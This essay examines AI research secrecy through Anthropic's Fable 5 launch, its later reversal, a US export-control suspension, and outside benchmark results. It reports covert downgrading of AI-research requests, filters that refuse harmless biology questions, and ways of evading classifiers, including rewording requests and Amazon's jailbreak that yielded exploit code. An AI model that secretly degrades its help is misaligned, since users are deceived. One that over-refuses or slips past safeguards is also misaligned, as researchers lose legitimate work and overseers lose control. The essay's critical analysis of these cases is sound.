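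The rationale in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is that Fable 5 could speed up AI development as a whole. Anthropic worried in particular about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it also wanted technical enforcement because otherwise the people most willing to break the terms would gain the most.

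In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, his review of the system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz offers a reason for making the limit invisible. A visible downgrade shows users which requests trigger the classifier, so someone trying to evade it can reword a request until the notice disappears. To compensate, the developer has to flag many more requests, including harmless ones, whereas a hidden limit can stay narrow.

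Mowshowitz still thought the hidden limit was a serious mistake, because it would make far more people suspicious than it affected. In his view, a visible downgrade of 0.3 percent of requests would do less damage than a hidden one that left people worried about 3 percent of them. The worry is especially damaging in research, because when an experiment fails after a model has helped to design it, the researcher needs to know whether the idea or the model's help was at fault.

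Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected the objections that appeared within hours:

- Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, called the hidden limit appalling and said that it painted Anthropic as "anti-science".
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, said that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.
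- Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, said that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, said that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. He thought concentrating these abilities would slow science and harm humanity on balance.

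Lambert developed his criticism in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product, and found the visible filters for hacking and biology consistent even when frustrating. He asked why AI development did not get the same kind of filter. To him, the difference made the limit on AI development look like an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead. He granted that the limit would affect few users, but said they included the people who spread AI, and an understanding of it, beyond the leading laboratories.

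This is a good reply to the 0.03 percent figure. A small share of traffic can contain much of the outside research on how to build language models, because few organisations do that work. But the figure doesn't show which organisations were affected. The limit would concentrate knowledge far more if they were mainly universities and non-profits than if they were rival companies.

Neyshabur's examples include work outside Anthropic's stated target. Anthropic expected no effect on the vast majority of AI research, and a biologist who uses an existing model to analyse tumours isn't building a frontier language model. But a team that trains a large model on genetic data may need much of the same software for running many machines at once as a frontier language model developer. A filter would have to tell the two teams apart, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its filter's accuracy.

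Anthropic quickly agreed to make the limit visible, and had told Fortune so by 10 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card. Its apps now sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. When programs called the model directly, Anthropic blocked flagged requests and gave a reason. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic said its main target was foreign adversaries, since banning their accounts achieved little. He also reports that Ball credited the company with correcting its mistake quickly and considered the remaining safeguards crude but basically necessary.

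After the reversal, Anthropic still restricted researchers but no longer deceived them about it. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert said he could now at least tell when he was restricted. He still objected to a few laboratories mediating future discoveries, because science advances when many independent people evaluate one another's ideas. He wanted Anthropic to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards.

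Visibility also had the drawback Mowshowitz described. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms. A reader of Lambert's post complained that the filter had flagged a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning, though one anecdote isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

Another criticism compares AI models to other computing platforms. Customers would object if Microsoft barred them from using its tools to write competing software, or if Google barred them from using its search engine to research a rival one. Anthropic had also benefited from research that others published freely, above all Google researchers' 2017 description of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The platform comparison is imperfect because an advanced model might do part of a rival's engineering, which a search engine doesn't do. Customers can also switch to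 another company's model, but if every leading company adopted the same rule, researchers outside those companies could use only open models.

### Whether the leading laboratory should restrict itself first

Howard proposed a different rule for anyone who wants to slow down AI that improves AI. As Willison (2026) quotes him, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no single company would pull further ahead. Howard added that he did not want a slowdown himself, but argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should restrict itself first.

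The frontier would keep moving under Howard's rule, with different firms taking the lead in turn. A rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. The rule would then bind that rival, and the company it had overtaken could use the new model to catch up. Howard is right, however, that his rule would spread power more evenly than Anthropic's, which denied outsiders help that its own staff continued to receive. Anthropic reported extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before the release, including for research on how to steer models.

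The best answer to Howard is that it matters which laboratory leads. If a careful laboratory stops using its best model while less careful ones keep using theirs, the next leader may have weaker safeguards. A laboratory can also monitor its own staff more closely than its customers, and it may need to use its best model to study that model's dangers. On this reasoning, a laboratory that barred only itself from using its best model could make the world less safe, even if it slowed progress a little.

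This answer addresses Anthropic's concern about developers without commensurate safeguards, but not its concern about the overall pace of AI development, because a leading company speeds that up whenever it uses its best model to build the next one. The answer also holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals, and here the company judged that for itself. A limit on all the leading laboratories, with outsiders checking how each used its own models, would meet Howard's objection without giving the lead to the least careful, but no single company can impose such a limit.

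Mowshowitz defends Anthropic by arguing that a company may legitimately refuse to let competitors use its product to build a competing one, and he suspects a mixture of commercial and safety motives. This defence is reasonable, but making it means dropping the claim that safety alone required the restriction. It also doesn't apply to academics who have no product to sell.

### What secrecy adds to money and computing power

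If every laboratory published all its papers and code, a university would still lack the chips to train a leading model, and companies could still offer its researchers higher pay. Some of the concentration that critics attribute to withholding would therefore exist without it.

Secrecy can't have started the concentration of model building, though it may have reinforced it, because companies were gaining on universities while openness was still common. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of notable models had grown steadily over the past decade. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without it, and withholding the code became the norm only by 2023.

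Secrecy clearly changes how much other people can learn from models they could never afford to build. Google had far more money and computing power than any university when it announced its language model BERT in 2018 and its image generator Imagen in 2022. Outsiders could still build on BERT because Google released it, but they could not study Imagen because Google withheld it. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since BERT was also small enough to run on university computers. A leading model today would reach fewer laboratories even with open weights.

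Olmo, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, shows what outsiders can learn when a developer documents its work. Stanford HAI could describe how the Olmo 3 team removed duplicate text, selected data for quality and changed the training material from one stage to the next, but it couldn't give even the parameter counts of several leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One Olmo model has about 32 billion parameters, against 3 trillion for xAI's Grok 4, and Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several tests, including a mathematics competition for school students. That overstates Olmo 3's result in the competition, where Stanford HAI's own chart gives it 78 percent and Grok 4 93 percent. Still, a non-profit got fairly close to the leading models and showed others how.

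Open release also spreads the work of adapting models. Model uploads to Hugging Face more than tripled from 2023 to 2025. Google and Meta once accounted for most downloads of the popular models there, but now account for a fairly small share. Downloads measure use rather than understanding, but people who adapt a model themselves don't have to wait for its maker to take an interest in their problem.

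Danger probably explains only a small part of what companies withhold. A parameter count, for instance, would help an attacker little. If laboratories stopped citing hazards, they would probably still keep most of this information secret for commercial reasons. Hazard claims matter because they are harder to oppose than commercial ones. A customer can call a commercial restriction unfair, but someone who objects to a safety restriction has to argue that the danger is small, often without access to the evidence.

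How much outsiders lose also depends on how fast the field is moving. As an illustration with assumed numbers, take the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it, and suppose that this length doubles every four months. Suppose too that outsiders trail by four months, the average gap for open-weight models in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Their share of the leaders' task length is then

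2^(−lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(−4 ÷ 4) = ½.

Suppose the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every four months, and outsiders are four months behind the leaders. When the leaders' model can handle 16-hour tasks, the outsiders' model can handle 8-hour tasks. A year later the figures are 128 and 64 hours. The ratio is still one half, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64. With a seven-month lag, outsiders would have only about 30 percent of the leaders' task length. If the length doubled once a year instead, a four-month lag would leave them with about 79 percent. The same delay therefore puts outsiders much further behind in a fast-moving field.

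The calculation applies to people who need a model's weights. Someone who can query the newest closed model isn't four months behind, except on requests that its owner blocks. A model that handles tasks twice as long also doesn't make research twice as fast. In June 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI, and said that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. A head start would compound most strongly if each model greatly sped up work on the next, but Anthropic's evidence did not yet show a speed-up that large.

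## The objection that firms decide what counts as dangerous

A company has a reason to keep even a harmless result secret, because secrecy preserves its head start over competitors. The same company usually decides whether the result is dangerous, both defining the hazard and judging whether its own work fits the definition. Other industries divide these roles. A drug company tests its own drug, for example, but a regulator decides how much evidence is enough and whether the company may sell the drug.

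The conflict of interest can push a company either way. Let B be the benefit of a release to everyone outside the company, H the harm they can expect from it, and G the company's own net gain, which is negative if secrecy pays better. Release does more good than harm overall if

B + G > H,

but a company that looked only to its own interest would release whenever G was above zero. Suppose, in made-up units, that B is 10, H is 4 and G is −1. A release would do 5 units of good on balance, but the company does better by withholding. If B is 2, H is 9 and G is 3, a release would do 4 units of harm on balance, and the company does better by releasing.

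An honest company will try to weigh B and H as well. But it has to estimate them, often from tests that nobody outside the company has seen, and people tend to resolve doubts in their own favour.

Secrecy is profitable when it protects a lead over rivals. It can also work as advertising, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to publish is telling investors that the model is powerful. Release is profitable when customers are waiting or a competitor is about to launch. Critics of withholding write mostly about excessive secrecy, but a company that sells access to a model has the same conflict of interest when it declares the model safe. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale although it had the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US and British governments and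 private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, but Anthropic made the final judgement that they were good enough.

The one good argument for letting companies decide is that they know the most about their models. They run the tests and can stop a release within hours. That supports letting a company impose a short hold and supply the evidence, but it is a poor reason to let the company make the final decision.

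### Evidence of mixed motives

Companies sometimes cite danger and competition together. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gave test results for the new language model but left out its size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

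OpenAI openly gave two motives, but it did not say which motive explained which omission. Because a single explanation covered everything, outsiders had little to question. They could have questioned a more specific claim, such as that the training method or the choice of hardware was dangerous to disclose.

Google's reported reasons were more plainly commercial. According to a news report excerpted on the technology site Slashdot, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his researchers in February 2023 to hold off on sharing their work. He said OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers.

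In April 2025 the Financial Times described stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former researchers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini, Google's own model, look bad. The company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind answered that it still shares much of its research, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

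These accounts come from unnamed staff, who may have been unhappy about their own papers, but they fit Dean's earlier instruction. The reported reasons were commercial, so the accounts don't show that DeepMind used danger as a pretext. But they show that a company's internal reviewers, given the power, may block material such as unflattering test results. If the same reviewers could also mark a paper as hazardous, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was unflattering.

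### Fable 5's biology filters

Anthropic erred towards caution with its biology filters, to its own disadvantage. When it launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The biology classifier sent most questions about biological work to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider triggered the switch by asking what mitochondria are. Questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer also triggered it. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling said the filter fired at the start of new sessions, even when the only input was "Hello".

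Anthropic made the filter so broad because the model had become very good at scientific reasoning. Knowledge that helps a legitimate researcher could also help someone design a pathogen, so the company no longer thought it was enough to block questions plainly about weapons. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* gives the company's estimate that fallbacks of all kinds occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. But that figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so it is a poor guide to how often a disease modeller lost the better model.

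Anthropic responded within a day or so that it was working to reduce the false alarms, and that approved biologists could apply to use Mythos 5. On 7 August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own tests.

Anthropic seems not to have gained commercially from these refusals. Biologists were paying for its best model and getting an older one, which gave them a reason to try a competitor. The filters are therefore better evidence of sincere concern than Fable 5's limits on AI development, which restricted possible rivals.

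Anthropic's sincerity didn't mean it had drawn the line in the right place, however. For most of the summer, researchers who thought the filter was wrong could complain in public or ask Anthropic for an exemption, and Anthropic judged both the complaints and the requests. Outsiders also can't tell from the 85 percent figure how much of the improvement came from a more accurate filter and how much from a decision to accept more risk.

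### How to tell sincere secrecy from strategic secrecy

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives. But a company that really fears misuse can easily make some commitments that would be hard for one that wants an excuse to withhold research.

One such commitment is to publish the criteria for withholding a model before testing it. A company that does this can't later change its definition of danger to suit itself without someone noticing. OpenAI announced its concerns about GPT-2 together with its decision to withhold the model, so nobody could compare the decision with an earlier standard.

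A company's claim of danger is also more credible when acting on it means losing sales, because the company then has a reason not to exaggerate. It has little such reason when it leaves its training method out of a paper, since it gives up little and slows its rivals. Lost sales are weaker evidence if the restriction attracts enough publicity to make up for them.

If a restriction has an expiry date, a company that still fears misuse must explain what is still dangerous in order to extend it. This limits the damage if the original reason was bad. An expiry date doesn't prove good faith, since DeepMind's embargo reportedly had a six-month limit and a commercial purpose.

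Finally, a company can let people appeal a decision to reviewers who did not make it. Critics of Fable 5 had to rely on public protest. That worked quickly against the hidden limit on AI development, but protest favours people with large audiences, and a graduate student with a blocked request may not have one.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several laboratories have made the same discovery, and any of them can publish it without asking the others. Each honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and publishes if so. Whether the discovery is published then depends on the most optimistic laboratory, whose estimate is likely to be too high. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

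The danger grows with the number of laboratories. If publication would in fact be harmful, and each of n laboratories has an independent chance p of misjudging it as safe, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each laboratory independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish a harmful result, at least one of five laboratories would publish it 41 percent of the time, and at least one of ten would do so 65 percent of the time. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, is worst for acts that nobody can undo, such as releasing a model's weights.

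A laboratory can use this argument to defend withholding. If it thinks publication is safe but sees that others with the same result have kept quiet, it should doubt its own judgement. But the argument does little to justify leaving the decision to each company. In the example, one laboratory that decides never to publish lowers the risk only from 41 to 34 percent, because four others can still act alone. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview likewise did not stop Z.ai from releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 a few months later.

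Deciding together works much better. If the five laboratories in the example followed a majority vote, they would publish the harmful result less than 1 percent of the time, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. But if each laboratory could veto publication, the most fearful one would decide, and useful research would stay secret too often.

The calculation assumes that the laboratories make independent errors. But companies read the same papers, hire from the same universities and have similar commercial interests, so they may well make the same mistake. A vote among them would reduce random error but leave any bias they share, such as a preference for keeping methods away from newcomers. To correct for that bias, the group would need members who don't profit from the result.

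### A proposal for review committees

In 2019, EFF called for independent researchers to agree on a process for these decisions. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a detailed one in July 2026, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Researchers who make claims about AI safety would publish their evidence by default, and could withhold part of it as an information hazard only if a review committee agreed.

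The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert. It would still have to name an external reviewer whenever it claimed a method reduced the risk of catastrophic failure. For claims that support the deployment of a model or a government policy, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that review medical research.

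Before approving a restriction, the members would have to complete and sign a form covering

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect;
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger;
- how much to disclose, with options that include redacted publication, access for vetted researchers and delayed release;
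- a date or condition for considering wider release.

A missing answer would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee would then publish a log entry with the type of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the date of the next review and the names of the members who signed, but would keep the dangerous details secret. Outsiders could object that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction had stayed in place past its review date. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would be new to the case.

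The form would have ruled out the GPT-4 report's combined explanation, because competition doesn't answer the question of who could misuse the training method. Navaie also scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2, and the GPT-4 report scored 0 for disclosure. A paper can withhold material and still get full marks, but only if it lists what is missing, justifies the omission, offers some route to access and states when the authors will reconsider.

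The committee's safety reviewer must be independent of the study but not of the company, so a company could fill every seat with its own staff for routine research. Navaie doesn't specify who appoints the members or how they vote, and the unilateralist's curse shows how much a voting rule can change the result. The procedure covers only research evidence, so it would not have decided whether Anthropic could sell Fable 5.

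Getting companies to adopt such reviews is also difficult, as Navaie acknowledges. A company that accepts them on its own spends time and discloses information while its rivals don't. Navaie suggests that conferences, funders or regulators make the rules compulsory. A conference can reject a paper that doesn't comply, but it can't enforce the rules when a company decides not to submit a paper, as DeepMind reportedly did with the ones it blocked. Navaie tested only the scoring system, mostly with one person scoring, and describes the whole code as a proposal that still needs validation.

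### The US government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can restrict companies that ignore journals and conferences. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to foreign nationals unless it obtained a licence. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

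Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter to Anthropic but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

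Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, suspending Fable 5 kept little from an attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Amazon and the government could repeat the comparison.

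Lawyers and members of Congress questioned how the government made the decision. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals from every country. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives its weights or code. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

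Two Democratic and two Republican House members had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the order and the technical tests behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria would be used to lift the order, and who would decide.

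At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. For the technical assessment, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, although this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

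Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge complained that neither users nor, apparently, Anthropic had any say in how much caution was enough.

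In this case, the government's involvement shifted the objection from the company to the state more than it answered it. Commerce doesn't sell AI models, so it had no sales to protect, but governments have interests of their own. Fortune (2026) reports that the Department of War had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give it full access to Claude. No evidence shows that this dispute influenced Commerce, a different department, but the government was hardly a neutral judge of the company. Officials also have a reason to be overcautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for a cyberattack than for research that never happened.

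The order would also fail the tests for sincere secrecy. Commerce published no criteria beforehand, set no expiry date and bore little of the burden, which fell on Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had to apply to the department that had imposed the restriction.

Government decisions are subject to checks that company decisions aren't, since legislators can question officials in public and courts can overturn their orders. Both began to happen within weeks. But this scrutiny depends on evidence, which the government, like a company, can keep secret. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that, shortly before the suspension, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

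State power can also make companies more secretive. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that American companies already limit their best models because they fear a ban. His example is Hugging Face, which could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack on its systems because both companies restrict help with cybersecurity.

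Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, by Anthropic's account of its tests. A published scale would let outsiders check whether a company or a government had followed its own rules. But the drafters of this one also sell AI models or depend on them, so the conflict of interest would return unless people outside the industry helped to write it.

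## The objection that withholding blocks independent checks

A published scale for rating jailbreaks helps outsiders only if they can also see the evidence being rated. EFF objected in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 prevented independent checks, which are tests of a claim by people the claimant doesn't control and can't stop from publishing.

### What an independent check needs

An independent checker needs access to whatever the claim is about, such as a model, a dataset or a filter. The developer also has to describe its own test in enough detail for others to repeat it or find its flaws. The check needs a standard for judging the result, preferably one the developer set before it knew the result. The checker must also be free to publish, even if the result embarrasses the developer.

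Some claims take more access to check than others. If a company says its model can solve a certain kind of programming problem, outsiders can give the model similar problems and count the correct answers. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better elicitation, such as clearer instructions or better tools, might have improved its performance.

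It is harder to check that a model's ability is dangerous than to check that the model has it. A high score on a virology test doesn't show that a novice could use the model to make a virus. Checkers have to compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with a search engine or an older model, and then decide how large a difference is too large. They also need the model without its filters, since the filters block the questions they need to ask.

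To check that safeguards work, the tester needs the product with its filters on and permission to attack them. Failed attacks are only modest evidence. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, by a standard statistical rule that puts the upper limit near 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who could try another 300 times would get through with a probability of

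1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may do better than this.

### The circularity in claims of danger

Critics argue that when companies withhold a model as dangerous, they also withhold the evidence that is supposed to justify doing so. The best evidence would be the model's answers to dangerous questions, but publishing those answers would spread the danger, so the company keeps them private too.

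Withholding the answers doesn't show whether the company's claim is true. An honest company with a dangerous model would withhold them, but so would a company that was mistaken about the danger or looking for an excuse for secrecy.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much a bare claim is worth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose too that the company would announce a danger 90 percent of the time if there were one, and 30 percent of the time if there were not. After the announcement, the reader should put the chance of danger at

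(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 percent.

If the danger had been reported by an independent tester who misses 5 percent of real dangers and raises false alarms in 5 percent of safe cases, the chance that it was real would be about 83 percent. Readers also have to guess how often the company raises false alarms, because they could learn that only from a record of earlier claims that other people had checked.

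Claims of safety can be just as circular, because a company that calls its model safe based on an unpublished test also asks people to trust a result they cannot inspect.

### Outside tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the public, so outsiders had more access to it than to most models that a developer considers dangerous. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that several organisations could not fully test the model in June 2026.

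In Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, testers had to search a separate log to learn whether Fable 5 or its fallback, Opus 4.8, had done the work. Testers who called the model from their own programs, through the API, got a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 retry the question.

Testers therefore had to decide how to handle the flagged questions. If they let Opus 4.8 answer them, they measured what a customer would get, but credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. If they counted refusals as failures, the score didn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. If they left out the flagged questions, they compared models fairly on the rest, but learned nothing about Fable 5's performance on the subjects Anthropic considered dangerous.

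Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release with access from Anthropic. Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions, and the combination scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, the highest of any model at the time. The tests used Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of tasks, mostly scientific questions, but only 2 percent of the time on a set of office-work tasks. Anthropic's own figure was under 5 percent of users' sessions.

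One of its tests, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of very hard academic questions. Fable 5 with fallback scored 53 percent, just over 7 points more than Opus 4.8 alone, but Opus 4.8 answered the 9 percent of questions that were flagged. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on those questions in both runs, the whole lead came from the other 91 percent, where Fable 5 must have been ahead by about 7 ÷ 0.91 = 7.7 points. The test doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done on the flagged questions. If it had answered them itself, its total could have been anywhere from 44 to 62 percent.

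In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Vals AI, another testing company, explains that Fable 5 refused so often on biology and cybersecurity that the company also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The Batch reports that Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall index barely changed, falling from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. But the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

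If both GPQA scores come from the same run, they give a rough idea of how often Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures removes only the points that Opus 4.8 earned, or 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 percent of the test. Fable 5 therefore refused at least that share of the questions and answered at most 62.38 percent. Of the questions it answered, it got at least 55.56 ÷ 62.38, or 89 percent, right. The lower score is a poor measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science, but it matters to a scientist who wants to use the model without a fallback, because the refused questions would go unanswered.

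RareBench, which asks a model to diagnose rare diseases, produced an even more misleading number. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 put the right disease first in 20.9 to 27.7 percent of cases. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did so in only 0.36 percent, because the filter let just six responses through. The researchers treated the result as a measure of refusals. They had expected Opus 4.8 to take over when the filter blocked Fable 5, but it never did, probably because they used the API, where fallback is optional.

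On another medical test, the researchers collected 305 refused responses. In 39 of them, Fable 5 had produced substantial clinical reasoning before the filter blocked it, so the filter was screening answers as well as questions. LatchBio, a biology software firm, later found the same with the newer Fable 5.1. On most of its tests, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started to analyse the data.

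*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tested AI agents on long professional tasks taken from projects that experts had already completed. Fable 5 passed 22.0 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. According to The Batch, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, and its filter misclassified science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6 percent on those Opus 4.8 took over.

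These figures are slightly inconsistent. If Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35 percent of the tasks, the combined rate would be about 21.0 percent, not 22.0, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and takeovers differently. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is only about three tasks out of roughly 150, too few to say which model was better. Newer models have since done much better on a revised version of the test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9 percent.

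| Test | Opus models answer flagged requests | Another way of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92%, refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56%, refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | 22.0% | 22.8%, only tasks Fable 5 did alone |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03%, tasks with fallback as failures |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. ARC Prize hides them so that a model has to solve problems it has never seen. If a developer has held the questions, outsiders can't rule out that it trained a later model on them. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test without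 giving the questions away. By late July The Decoder was comparing the newer Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5 on one of the foundation's tests, so someone had evidently obtained a score for Fable 5.

All these testers were free to publish unflattering results, and several did. They showed that Fable 5 was very capable at many kinds of work and that its filters blocked much harmless science. But they could not check Anthropic's claim that the underlying model was dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, because the filters blocked the questions needed to test it. A refusal rate near 100 percent on ordinary test questions also does not show that the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, who would disguise the request, and Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within days.

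Anthropic could also change the filters without changing the model's name. It added the stricter cybersecurity classifier before putting Fable 5 back on sale after the government's suspension. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the testing company Mercor reports that Fable 5's score on its programming test fell by about 10 points, to 54.8 percent. Almost all of the loss was in debugging, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. On Mercor's test of legal, banking and consulting work, Fable 5 solved 243 tasks, compared with 246 in June. This pattern supports Mercor's explanation that the new classifier sent more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8.

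Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development had been worse for testers. While it was in force, a tester who saw a low score on that work could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had deliberately weakened it. Anthropic recorded the later change in the system card's list of revisions, so readers can at least see that a score from the first days may be for a different product.

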